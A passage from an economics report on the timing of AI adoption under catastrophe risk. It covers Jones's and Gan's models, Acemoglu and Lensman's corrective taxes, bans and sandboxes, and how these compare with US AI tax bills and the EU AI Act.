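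In his case with γ at 2, growth of 10 per cent and a halved death rate, the highest acceptable risk is 29 per cent. If the risk is 20 per cent, adopting now is much better than never adopting. But waiting a year is better still if safety work during that year reduces the risk by a quite modest amount, more than about 0.26 percentage points. If the year of waiting also carried a 0.1 per cent risk of some other catastrophe that AI would have prevented, the reduction would have to be about 0.34 points.

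A general-audience extension of Jones's paper, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, looked at how long such a pause should last. Its calculations, corrected in August 2025 for a coding error, show that some pause is best in certain cases.

The value of waiting depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan considers a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk from an AI laboratory without delaying it by more than a year. In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. That would take at least 17 months with all the laboratory's computing power devoted to safety research. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the regulator can allow 30 months in total. The regulator cannot meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive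 as Gan assumes.

A laboratory can start late without falling further behind because its computing power keeps growing. In the scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a laboratory that spends the first year on safety can then follow its original development path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use some of the rest for more safety research. At the assumed productivity, the plan of this kind that keeps both promises with the least loss to customers begins with seven and a half months of safety work. Under that plan, customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

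Some of the protection requires no delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a laboratory that moves computing power from its customers to safety research and keeps development on schedule. This lowers a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance to 14 per cent. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the development period. A pause should therefore be judged by the safety it adds beyond what the laboratory could achieve without one.

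In Gan's model, a laboratory should do more of its safety work early, when it has less computing power, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, society should spend more on safety as it gets richer. One reason for the difference is that the danger in Gan's model ends with the development period, so safety knowledge gained late reduces risk for only a short time. Gan also values customer services equally at every date and assumes that safety progress depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety research, not the amount. If progress instead required a great deal of computing power, the case for doing safety research early would be weaker.

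### When the extinction risk is itself unknown

Koh and Sanguanmoo note that Jones treats the risks as known, as do Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Jones keeps the yearly risk at 1 per cent however long society has used AI safely. In Acemoglu and Lensman's calibration, the yearly risk also starts at 1 per cent but falls with every year of safe use. If Jones's society faced this falling risk and γ were 2, the best period of use would lengthen from 4.5 years to about 7.3. With logarithmic utility, society should never stop using AI, because the total risk cannot exceed the initial belief of 20 per cent, while consumption, and therefore utility, can grow without limit.

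Learning by using the technology is dangerous because the only bad news is extinction. Information that arrives while the technology is not in use has the opposite effect on policy. In Jones's one-off choice, with γ at 2, growth of 10 per cent and no change in mortality, a 3 per cent chance that adoption would kill everyone is below his limit of 4.9 per cent, so society should adopt now if it can learn nothing more. If research would eventually reveal whether the technology is fatal, society should be willing to wait up to 23 years for the answer. If AI would also halve the death rate, the longest worthwhile wait falls to about three and a half years, because many people whom AI would have saved die in each year of delay.

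A model that combined these approaches would have to track at least three quantities over time: the belief that the technology is harmful, consumption (which sets the value of life), and safety knowledge. It would also need a source of information other than the disaster itself, such as near misses or laboratory tests.

The planner also could no longer choose a technology for each sector separately. If a failure in one sector can kill everyone, the potential damage includes the output of all the other sectors. If people value extra consumption less as they get richer, the benefit of adopting in one sector also depends on how much the rest of the economy already produces. The damage threshold, L, relies on judging each sector on its own, so it would no longer be enough to describe the best policy.

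## Why firms adopt too early, and the taxes that correct it

A firm that bears only part of the damage from a disaster has too little reason to wait. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, this can bring adoption forward by more than a decade and can lead dangerous sectors to adopt before safer ones.

### The firm's adoption condition

Each sector has one firm, which keeps all of the sector's output as profit. If disaster strikes and the firm is locked in, society suffers damage of δQN a year, of which the firm bears γQN. This share might include repairs, lost customers or compensation. The firm has the same discount rate and belief as the planner, and knows that it may be unable to withdraw.

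The steps that led to the planner's condition therefore apply again, with γ in place of δ. The firm uses the new technology when

αQN − QO > μλη × [QO/(ρ − gO) + (γ − α)QN/(ρ − gN)]

In year 29 of the calibration with 2.6 per cent growth, a sector gains 19.0 a year from using the new technology, on a scale where the old technology's output that year is 100. If social damage in the sector is 4 and private damage is 2, the expected loss from lock-in is 42.2 a year for society but 18.7 for the firm. The firm therefore adopts, although society loses 23 a year on balance.

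Society and the firm face the same damage threshold, L. Society wants a sector to switch once δ is below L, and the firm switches once γ is. Earlier results about the threshold therefore hold for firms too, including the odd one that a technology growing at close to the discount rate should spread more slowly. Firms would also delay adopting such a technology, but not for long enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that γ is at least as large as α, so a firm would stop using the technology after a disaster if it could. A firm that bore less might keep using it even after everyone knew it was harmful.

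### How early firms adopt

To illustrate the gap, Acemoglu and Lensman set private damage equal to the square root of social damage. A firm then bears all of the damage in a sector where social damage is 1, half where it is 4, and about 45 per cent where it is 5. The table gives the adoption dates that follow from the formula for L.

| Social damage δ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
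| Private damage γ | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Best year, 2.6% growth | 18 | 29 | 35 | 40 | 43 |
| Firm's year, 2.6% growth | 18 | 23 | 27 | 29 | 31 |
| Best year, 3.8% growth | 9 | 37 | 48 | 54 | 59 |
| Firm's year, 3.8% growth | 9 | 26 | 33 | 37 | 40 |

The most dangerous sectors adopt too early by the widest margin, because their firms bear the smallest share of the damage. At 2.6 per cent growth, firms take about 12 years to go from the first adoption to the last, while the best path takes 25 years.

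The gap between firms' total adoption and the best level is therefore largest late in the process. In year 20, firms have adopted the technology in 7 per cent of sectors, while the best level is 3 per cent. By year 30, the figures are 92 and 29 per cent. If disaster struck in year 30, locked-in sectors would do 5.7 times as much damage a year as on the best path, because more sectors would be locked in and the extra ones are more dangerous.

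Acemoglu and Lensman chose the square root for illustration and do not estimate how much damage firms really bear. If every firm bore all of it, firms would adopt on the best dates. If every firm bore damage of only 1, the least the model allows here, the whole economy would switch in year 18. So at 2.6 per cent growth, the externality could bring full adoption forward by 0 to 25 years.

The results also depend on the assumption that firms keep all of the output. Customers usually get part of the benefit through lower prices or better products, which gives firms a reason to adopt too late. If the firm facing a private damage of 2 kept only half of the extra output before a disaster, with its losses unchanged, it would wait until about year 38 without any policy, close to society's best date of 40. The case for a tax is therefore strongest where firms keep most of the gains and bear little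 of the harm.

### Adopting in the wrong order

In the square-root example, firms adopt too soon but in the right order. The order can also be wrong, as when AI-generated disinformation is profitable for a social media platform.

Suppose a platform has a social damage of 4 but bears only 1, while a manufacturer has a social damage of 2 and bears all of it. At 2.6 per cent growth, the manufacturer adopts in year 29, as it should. The platform should wait until year 40 but adopts in year 18, so the more damaging firm adopts first.

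An economy can therefore have roughly the right amount of adoption, but in sectors that should have waited. A regulator who watches only the overall share of firms using the technology would miss this.

A real platform may fit the model less well than the example suggests. If it profits from disinformation, its private damage could be close to zero, below the minimum Acemoglu and Lensman assume. Such a firm would adopt the new technology as soon as it was even slightly better than the old one, and would keep using it after a disaster even if withdrawal was easy. Delaying adoption would then correct only part of the problem, and the government would also need a tax or prohibition that applied after the disaster.

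### A tax for each sector

A use tax, τ, lowers the firm's gain from the new technology by τ a year until a disaster happens. The firm now adopts when αQN − QO − τ exceeds its expected loss from lock-in. To make its choice match the planner's, the tax must equal the difference between society's expected loss and the firm's. The terms for lost output cancel, which leaves

τ = μλη × (δ − γ)QN/(ρ − gN)

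The corrective tax equals the yearly chance of disaster and lock-in multiplied by the discounted value of all the damage that would fall on others. It is higher in sectors that are harder to withdraw from or whose firms bear less of the damage. A sector that bears all the damage it causes should pay no tax, however dangerous it is.

In the sector with a social damage of 4 and a private damage of 2, at 2.6 per cent growth, the tax starts at 71 per cent of the new technology's output. It falls to 47 per cent after ten years, 30 per cent after twenty and 19 per cent after thirty. The rate is 12 per cent near year 40, when the sector is due to adopt. The firm pays nothing until then because it does not use the technology.

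Over time, the falling belief lowers the amount of tax, while the improving technology raises it. The tax grows each year at the rate

gN − λ(1 − μ)

In the sector just described, the tax falls by 1.4 per cent in the first year, and its rate of decline later approaches 2.4 per cent a year. The tax can also rise before it falls. At 3.8 per cent growth, it would rise as long as the belief was above 24 per cent.

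Once the belief is small, it falls at close to the arrival rate, λ, so the tax shrinks to zero only if λ is larger than gN. In the calibration, λ is 5 per cent, and the tax eventually disappears at either growth rate. If a harmful technology took fifty years on average to cause its disaster, λ would be 2 per cent. At 2.6 per cent growth, the tax would then eventually rise by about 0.6 per cent a year for ever, even as society became almost certain that the technology was safe.

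The technology would not necessarily become less attractive. Output grows at 2.6 per cent, so the tax would still shrink towards zero as a share of output, and every sector would still adopt eventually. Acemoglu and Lensman's condition is about the amount of tax, not whether the tax continues to hold firms back.

The formula gives a rate that works at every moment, but a government could get the same adoption date with a simpler schedule, because the firm needs to face the exact rate only on the day it should switch. In year 35, the formula gives 15 per cent of output, but any tax above about 7 per cent would keep the sector in the example from adopting. A constant rate of 12 per cent from the start would delay adoption until year 40 and then allow it permanently, because the sector's gain from the technology keeps growing relative to its expected loss.

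A constant rate has two drawbacks. First, to choose it, the government must work out the switching date in advance, which requires knowing how productive the new technology is in that sector. The formula for τ does not include α or the old technology's output, because the firm already takes those into account. Second, if a near miss doubled the belief, the constant rate would stay at 12 per cent and allow a dangerous sector to keep operating, while the formula would double the tax at once.

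### Charging once, or charging afterwards

Acemoglu and Lensman note that a government could instead charge firms when they first introduce the technology. To match the use tax, this adoption tax must equal the discounted value of the use taxes the firm would expect to pay before any disaster. That value is τ/(ρ + λ − gN), or 15.6 times the current year's use tax at 2.6 per cent growth. The firm in the example would owe 11 years of output if it adopted at the start, but 1.9 years if it adopted in year 40. Firms would have to know in advance how the charge would fall, because the prospect of a lower charge is part of why they wait.

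A third option is to wait until after a disaster and then charge each locked-in firm a Pigouvian tax for the damage it does to others. In the two-period example, the government could have charged the firm 50 after any harm instead of 10 in advance, since a 0.2 chance of paying 50 also costs the firm 10 in expectation.

Acemoglu and Lensman leave such taxes out because the analysis would be almost identical and because firms might not believe the threat. Once a disaster has happened, every firm that can return to the old technology has already done so, and the rest cannot. The tax would therefore change nobody's behaviour, and a government might well decide not to collect it. The firm in the example would already be losing an amount equal to its whole output every year, and it would owe twice that amount in tax. It might go bankrupt, and a firm that expects to avoid the tax this way has little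 reason to be careful beforehand.

### Why one rate cannot change the order

Setting a different tax for each sector requires separate estimates for every sector, which Acemoglu and Lensman expect to be hard to get. A single rate for all sectors would be simpler. Suppose, as in the main model, that all sectors have the same α and η.

At any moment, all firms then have the same gain from adopting and pay the same tax. Their expected losses differ only because their private damages differ. If a firm with a private damage of 2 finds it worth adopting despite the tax, a firm with a private damage of 1 must too, because it has the same after-tax gain and less to lose. So a common tax, whether high or low, rising or falling, can delay both firms, but it cannot make the firm with the lower private damage adopt after the other.

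A common tax cannot bring in both the platform and the manufacturer at the right time. If it let the manufacturer adopt in year 29, it would also let in the platform, eleven years too soon. Keeping the platform out until year 40 would also keep out the manufacturer, which would lose eleven years of worthwhile use. When the two rankings are completely opposed, the best common tax keeps everyone out until a single date and then lets everyone in, which a temporary prohibition could do just as well.

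A common tax can produce the best path only if private and social damages rank the sectors in the same order, so that a sector with a higher δ always has a higher γ. Acemoglu and Lensman call such damages positively affiliated and write γ = κ(δ), where κ is an increasing function. Two sectors with the same private damage must also have the same social damage. Otherwise, their firms would want to adopt on the same day under any common tax, and the government could not stagger them.

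When the rankings do agree, the right tax is

τ = μλη × [L − κ(L)]QN/(ρ − gN)

This tax is the one the sector-specific formula gives for the sector that is just due to adopt, whose social damage is exactly L. It leaves that sector's firm indifferent between the two technologies. Private damages are higher in more dangerous sectors, so firms in less dangerous sectors use the new technology and firms in more dangerous ones don't. The government therefore has to get the rate right for only one sector at a time.

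The table compares this tax with the sector-specific taxes in the square-root example at 2.6 per cent growth. All rates are percentages of the new technology's output.

| Year | Sector tax, δ = 2 | Sector tax, δ = 4 | Sector tax, δ = 5 | Common tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21% | 71% | 99% | 0% |
| 10 | 14% | 47% | 65% | 0% |
| 20 | 9% | 30% | 42% | 1% |
| 30 | 6% | 19% | 26% | 7% |
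| 40 | 3% | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| 43 | 3% | 10% | 14% | 14% |

The common tax rises over time, while every sector-specific tax falls. The common tax is zero until year 18 because no firm wants to adopt before then. It then rises because the damage that firms cause but do not bear grows, which outweighs the fall in the perceived risk of disaster. After year 43 every sector should be using the technology, so the government could abolish the tax without affecting adoption.

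The common tax and the separate taxes lead to the same adoption dates but charge firms very different amounts. In year 40, the firm with a social damage of 1 does no uncompensated harm, yet it pays 12 per cent of its output under the common tax. Under separate taxes, the average firm using the technology would pay less than 6 per cent. In the model, these payments are only a transfer from firms to the government. In practice, firms in safe sectors would have good reason to object, and some might hide their use of the technology to avoid the tax.

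### When sectors also differ in productivity and lock-in

The formula for the sector-specific tax barely changes when sectors differ in α and η. Each sector's tax uses that sector's probability of lock-in, and α still does not appear in the formula.

In their appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman write that a common tax can restore the best path if and only if firms left alone would adopt in the best order. They add that this is guaranteed when damages are ranked alike, though that condition is usually stricter than necessary.

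Social and private damages can rank sectors in opposite orders. Suppose one sector has a social damage of 3, a private damage of 1.5 and a lock-in probability of 0.25, while another has a social damage of 2, a private damage of 1.8 and a lock-in probability of 0.5. The first sector has the higher social damage but should still adopt first, because it can withdraw much more easily. It should adopt near year 26, and the second near year 29. The first sector's firm is also more eager to adopt, so a common tax can make both firms adopt on time.

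Firms can adopt in the wrong order even when private and social damages rank the sectors alike. Suppose one sector has an α of 1 and a social damage of 3, and another has an α of 1.05 and a social damage of 4. Private damage is again the square root of social damage, so both measures are higher in the second sector. The first sector should adopt in year 35 and the second a little over a year later. Without intervention, the second adopts near year 25 and the first near year 27. The order reverses because the firm in the second sector gets the whole benefit of its higher productivity but bears only about a quarter of the extra damage.

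A common tax can mistime adoption even if firms would adopt in the best order without it. If the private damages in the same two sectors were 1.6 and 2.2, the untaxed firms would adopt in the right order, the first in year 25 and the second in year 26. But a tax has to delay them by about ten years, during which the belief falls while the second sector's productivity advantage remains. By year 35 the second firm is more eager to adopt than the first, so a common tax low enough to let the first adopt would let both adopt. A common tax therefore requires the firms to be in the right order at the dates when they are due to adopt. The timing errors here are about a year, but larger differences in productivity could make them longer.

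### What a tax authority would need to know

To set a sector's tax with the formula, an authority needs the probability that the technology is harmful, the arrival rate, the sector's chance of lock-in, and the damage that would fall on others. It also needs the technology's current quality and growth rate, and a discount rate. For the common tax, it also needs the damage threshold and how private damage varies with social damage.

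Some mistakes in setting the tax have limited effects. If the authority taxed a sector with a social damage of 4 as if the damage were 3, the firm would adopt in year 35, which would be the best date if the damage really were 3. If the authority estimated the social damage correctly but thought the firm bore 1 of it when it actually bore 2, the firm would wait until year 43. A mistaken growth rate can do more harm. In year 30, the formula gives this sector a tax of 19 per cent of output if growth is 2.6 per cent, and 132 per cent if growth is 3.8 per cent.

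Acemoglu and Lensman think it is reasonable to assume that regulators know something about where the dangers are. They cite the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which put stricter rules on uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement. Such a classification roughly ranks sectors by social damage. But a tax also depends on how much of the damage the firm would bear, which can range from hardly any to most of it among firms in the same class.

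### How lawmakers propose to tax AI

Proposals for AI taxes multiplied in the United States during 2026, but most of them are not meant to address disaster risk. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options that lawmakers have proposed, enacted or could adopt. The stated aims include raising revenue, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities, discouraging layoffs and checking the power of large companies. A few, such as a tax on data-centre emissions, are Pigouvian taxes on harm that is already happening. None of the stated aims is to price the chance of a future disaster.

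The closest proposal to a tax on use is a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August. It would tax tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process and that companies already count to bill customers. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that large AI companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever was higher. Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5 per cent or less, and would rise with unemployment above that.

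Acemoglu and Lensman count mass unemployment among the possible disasters, so there is a reason to tie the bill's tax rate to unemployment. But the bill's rate starts low and rises only after the harm has begun, which makes it more like a tax after a disaster than their sector-specific tax, which is highest at the start, when society knows least, and falls as the technology proves safe. The bill would also do little to make any one company cautious in advance, since a single company's layoffs hardly affect the national unemployment rate.

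The 3 per cent tax is also much smaller than the tax that would correct the firm's choice. If a firm spends 5 per cent of the value of its output on AI services and its supplier passes on the whole tax, the firm pays 0.15 per cent of the value of its output. In the sector with a social damage of 4 and a private damage of 2, a constant tax of that size would delay adoption by about six weeks. The constant tax that corrects the firm's choice is 12 per cent of output, and it delays adoption by almost eleven years.

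*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, presents the bill's tax as a way to pay for public jobs and help offset the tax advantage companies get from replacing workers, not as a way to set adoption dates. A low rate on a broad base may be sensible for those aims, but it would not correct the externality in this model.

Most of the other proposals also ignore what the AI is used for. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, with open-source models and personal devices exempt, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. The tax would be the same for a million tokens of political disinformation as for a million tokens of invoices. One provision of Casar's bill does depend on use. A company that runs an openly available model itself would pay the tax if it used the model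 to cut workforce costs.

Taxes on data centres are further from the point where the damage would occur. A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by data centres above 1 megawatt (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed taxing data centres' gross revenue at 10 per cent, while Senator Ron Wyden's draft does not set a rate but would charge the largest cloud companies a higher one (law firm Mayer Brown, *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress*, 2026).

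Leddy also cites analysts at the Tax Foundation, a think tank, who warn that withdrawing tax breaks from American data centres may drive investment overseas. If that happened, American schools and platforms could keep using the same systems, hosted abroad, and the potential damage to them would be no smaller. A use tax in Acemoglu and Lensman's sense would still apply to those users, wherever the computers were.

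Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal is the largest. According to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, it would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, paid in stock, on companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI. The tax would transfer a great deal of wealth, but it would give a school or a bank no direct reason to delay adoption, because they would not pay more for using AI this year than for waiting.

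Governments have a strong reason to favour taxes that raise revenue over taxes that correct early adoption. The Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion in corporate taxes in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. If AI replaced many workers, much of the payroll tax revenue would be at risk. An AI tax meant to replace it would need a base that stays large, so the government would gain as AI use spread. A corrective tax on a dangerous sector raises nothing while it works, because the sector is not yet using the technology. A government that came to depend on AI tax revenue would therefore have an incentive to set the rate low enough for dangerous sectors to adopt.

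## When the best regulation is a ban

A government can ban a technology instead of taxing it. To time a ban, it must know how much damage a sector could do, but not how much of that damage the firm would bear. In several situations in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, no sector, or hardly any, should use the new technology. In most of these, the ban should eventually end because society learns about the risk.

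### The first years

No sector should adopt while even the least dangerous one would lose by it. If δ₁ is the social damage in that sector, this is the case as long as

αQN − QO ≤ μλη × [QO/(ρ − gO) + (δ₁ − α)QN/(ρ − gN)]

In the calibration, δ₁ and α are both 1, so the second term disappears. Dividing by QO leaves

exp(q) − 1 ≤ μλη/(ρ − gO)

The left side is the new technology's lead over the old one. The right side starts at 0.25, so at first the new technology would have to be 25 per cent better to be worth using anywhere. As the belief falls, the required lead shrinks to 16 per cent after ten years and 11 per cent after eighteen. A technology growing at 2.6 per cent has built up that lead by year eighteen, so the period of zero adoption ends then.

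In the calibration, the government does not need to ban adoption in those years, because no firm wants to adopt then. The firm in the safest sector bears all the damage, so it waits until the right date without a ban. Every other firm bears at least as much damage and waits at least as long.

A ban would be useful if every sector were fairly dangerous. Suppose the lowest social damage in any sector were 2 and firms bore the square root of the damage they caused. At 2.6 per cent growth, firms would begin to adopt in year 23, but it would be better for society if none started before year 29. A ban on the whole economy would then be useful for six years, or for longer if some firms bore almost none of the damage.

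### Growth close to the discount rate

When damage is at least as large as output, growth close to the discount rate also keeps the best level of adoption near zero for decades. At 3.99 per cent growth, only about 3 per cent of sectors should be using the technology in year 50, compared with 58 per cent at 3.8 per cent growth. A sector with a social damage of 1.5 should wait until year 74.

Even so, the ban is temporary, because the belief eventually falls far enough for every sector to adopt whenever the growth rate is below the discount rate. If the firm in the sector just described bore the square root of the damage, it would adopt in year 60, so a ban would have to cover the last fourteen years.

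### When one tax has to cover every sector

When the sectors that do the most harm bear the least damage themselves, they adopt the technology first under any tax set at the same rate for every sector. The best such tax is therefore high enough to keep all sectors from adopting for a time, which amounts to a temporary ban.

In the calibration with 2.6 per cent growth, the damage threshold, L, is about 3.2 in year 36. If a tax led half the sectors to adopt the new technology, they would be those with damages between 3 and 5, which average 4. Society would lose the equivalent of 2.9 per cent of what the whole economy could produce with the technology. If the government let every sector adopt it, the average damage would be 3, and society would gain the equivalent of 1.3 per cent of that output. Letting in only some sectors is never the best choice, because each additional sector is safer than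 those already using the technology.

In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman show that the tax should keep every sector from adopting the technology until L reaches the average social damage, and then let them all adopt it. The average is 3 in the calibration, so adoption would start around year 35 with 2.6 per cent growth and around year 48 with 3.8 per cent.

The calibration cannot produce this case exactly. The firm in the safest sector bears at most 1, so firms in more dangerous sectors would have to bear less than 1, which is less than they produce. They might then keep using the technology after a disaster even if they could withdraw, so the two dates hold only if the government forbids continued use.

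A restriction that differs by sector does at least as well as this tax. The government could match the tax's effect by restricting every sector until the same date, and it would exempt the safest sectors only if that improved the result.

### What would make a ban permanent

Bans end in this model because the belief keeps falling while no disaster happens. Suppose instead that the belief stopped falling at some level m. The new technology's lead would continue to grow, but its gain per unit of quality can never exceed α. A sector should then never adopt if

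δ > α × [1 + (ρ − gN)/(mλη)]

If a disaster were certain to come some day, m would be 1. At 2.6 per cent growth, sectors with damage above 1.56 should then never adopt, and at 3.8 per cent growth the limit would be 1.08. The table gives the share of sectors that should never adopt if damages are spread evenly from 1 to 5.

| Level at which the belief settles | Never adopt, 2.6% growth | Never adopt, 3.8% growth |
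| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 86% | 98% |
| 50% | 72% | 96% |
| 20% | 30% | 90% |
| 10% | 0% | 80% |
| 5% | 0% | 60% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% |

At 2.6 per cent growth, fairly modest learning makes every ban temporary, because the belief only has to fall below 14 per cent. At 3.8 per cent growth, it must fall to 2 per cent. A permanent ban on dangerous sectors is therefore easier to justify for a fast-growing technology whose risks are hard to study.

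If society learned only from use, a ban would prevent the learning that could justify lifting it. The belief would stay at 20 per cent, and a planner who ignored the value of experiments would keep the whole economy from using the new technology until it was 25 per cent better. That would take 37 years at 2.6 per cent growth, about twice as long as when society learns by waiting.

The model can also justify a permanent ban without any such change in its assumptions. After a disaster, every sector where damage is at least as large as output should return to the old technology if it can, and never use the new one again. Firms that bear too little of the damage to abandon the new technology on their own would have to be made to do so by law. Jones's model of extinction risk can also justify a permanent ban, because its yearly risk never falls.

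### The sandbox, a ban on some sectors for some years

Acemoglu and Lensman propose a policy they call a regulatory sandbox. The government chooses a damage cutoff and an end date. Sectors with damage below the cutoff may use the technology at any time, and the others may not use it until the end date.

They prove that some sandbox is always better than no policy if every firm bears less than the full social damage. A ban on all sectors above some cutoff changes nothing if it ends on the day the first of their firms would have adopted anyway. Extending it by a short time holds back only the firms that have just begun to find the technology worthwhile. Such a firm is breaking even by its own reckoning, but it counts only part of the damage, so society loses when it adopts and gains from the extension. An endless ban would be a mistake because every sector is eventually worth admitting, so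 the best end date is later than the first firm's adoption date but still finite.

Once all the restricted firms would adopt if they could, the ban should end when L reaches the average damage in the sectors it covers. A higher cutoff leaves a more dangerous group under the ban, so the ban should last longer. At 2.6 per cent growth, it should end around year 35 if it covers everyone, around year 40 if the cutoff is 3, and between years 41 and 42 if the cutoff is 4.

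A free firm adopts too early just below the best cutoff, and a restricted firm adopts too late just above it. At the cutoff, society would lose equally from either error.

In the earlier tax example, the platform, with a social damage of 4, should adopt in year 40 but would adopt in year 18 without any policy. The manufacturer, with a social damage of 2, should adopt in year 29 and would do so without any policy. The best common tax leads both firms to adopt in year 35. A sandbox with a cutoff of 3 and an end date in year 40 lets the manufacturer adopt in year 29 and makes the platform wait until year 40, as each should.

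The next table compares policies in this two-firm case and in the square-root example, where the sectors rank the same by private and social damages. It gives the average loss per sector relative to the best path, discounted to the start and measured in years of a sector's initial output. In both cases, the new technology is worth about 14 years of initial output on the best path. The calculation weights each year by the chance that no disaster has happened yet. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that weight out of their expression for the value of a sandbox. This omission slightly changes the best cutoff but not the rule for the end date.

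| Policy at 2.6% growth | Loss, square-root example | Loss, platform and manufacturer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No policy | 0.34 | 1.40 |
| Ban on every sector until year 35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Best common tax | 0 | 0.10 |
| Best sandbox | 0.05 | 0 |

In the square-root example, the best sandbox ends in year 38 and has a cutoff of about 2.3, which leaves a third of sectors unrestricted. It removes about 85 per cent of the loss. The common tax does better because it lets sectors adopt one at a time. In the two-firm case, even a blanket ban removes more than nine tenths of the loss, because almost all of the loss comes from one firm adopting 22 years early.

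A badly chosen ban can do harm. In the square-root example, a ban on the whole economy that lasted beyond about year 43 would be worse than no policy.

The government can also combine a sandbox with a common tax. Suppose that the platform shares the economy with two firms that both adopt a little too early. One has a social damage of 2 and bears 1.5 of it, and the other has a social damage of 3 and bears 2. With only the sandbox, they adopt in years 24 and 29 instead of 29 and 35. Both adopt on time if a common tax keeps the safer firm out until year 29, when the tax is about 5 per cent of output, and then rises to about 7 per cent by year 35. Without the ban, the same tax would let the platform adopt before either firm. The ban holds back the platform, so the tax only has to delay firms that already adopt in the right order.

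This depends on putting sectors on the correct side of the cutoff. Sergio Rebelo, a finance professor at Northwestern University who has modelled AI regulation with João Guerreiro and Pedro Teles, doubts that regulators can do so reliably. In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), he accepts that banning a risky class of applications is useful and eliminates that class of risk. But he calls such bans "not enough", because a very novel system that regulators consider low-risk may still turn out to be very harmful. His team's model supports combining limited liability with safety testing that exempts minor changes.

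If the government wrongly left the platform free, society would lose about 2.8 years of that sector's initial output, compared with less than 0.4 years if it wrongly restricted the manufacturer until year 40. With these numbers, a government unsure which of the two firms it was dealing with should restrict the firm even if it thought there was only a one in eight chance that the firm was the platform.

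### Bans and dates in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which Acemoglu and Lensman cited as a draft, is now law. It bans some practices and sets special duties for "high-risk" uses.

The prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more that apply from 2 December 2026. These two cover AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, explains that a provider breaks the law if its system is meant to generate such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. The ability to generate the material does not by itself put a system under the ban.

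These prohibitions have no end date. They resemble the model's ban after a disaster more than its sandbox, because lawmakers were responding to a harm that had already appeared. The regulation cites the spread of these systems as a reason for the change.

The high-risk tier looks more like a sandbox, because it separates uses by how much harm they could do. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* lists critical infrastructure, education and employment among the high-risk areas. The rules for these uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028.

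The criteria for adding uses to the list are also close to the model's. The European Commission may add uses that pose a risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 7*). The Commission must consider how easily people can reverse the outcome, which corresponds roughly to η, and how large and likely the benefits are, which corresponds to α (text of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

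The Act's timing, however, is the reverse of a sandbox's. In the model, the government bans the technology in dangerous sectors at first and allows it later. In Europe, high-risk uses are mostly free of the Act's special duties at first and come under them later, with no end date. These duties, such as risk management and technical documentation, are also conditions for using AI, and a firm that meets them may go ahead. They work more like a cost that is higher in dangerous sectors than like a ban.

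The Act even gives providers a reason to launch early. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that expects the rules to be expensive can therefore avoid them for a time by launching before they apply, whereas a sandbox delays adoption in the dangerous sectors.

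The dates also don't follow any estimate of risk. The rules for the listed uses were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them by sixteen months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That may be a sensible reason to delay rules that companies could not yet follow, but it is unrelated to whether AI had come to look safer.

In the model, a law can use a fixed date instead of a belief because the belief falls along a known path, but this doesn't work if warnings are possible. Suppose a sandbox at 2.6 per cent growth is due to end in year 40, and a warning as strong as the one in the earlier example arrives in year 39. L falls from 3.8 to 1.2, but a ban with a fixed date would still end a year later and open the most dangerous sectors. A better law would make the end of the ban depend on the evidence.

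European law has a procedure that could serve this purpose. Springlex's *Article 112 Evaluation and review* sets out the Commission's duty to assess once a year whether the high-risk list or the list of prohibited practices needs amending. But the Commission only has to assess the lists, and the duty includes no threshold for how many incidents, or how many years without incidents, should move a use from one list to another.

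The Act uses the term "regulatory sandbox" differently from Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which a sandbox only limits exposure. In the Act, a sandbox produces information. It is a supervised setting where a company can develop and test a system for a limited time before release, under a plan agreed with the authorities. Each member state must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others.

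Finally, people may keep using a technology after it is banned. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites a Politico report that nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban began. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national bodies meant to enforce the Act.

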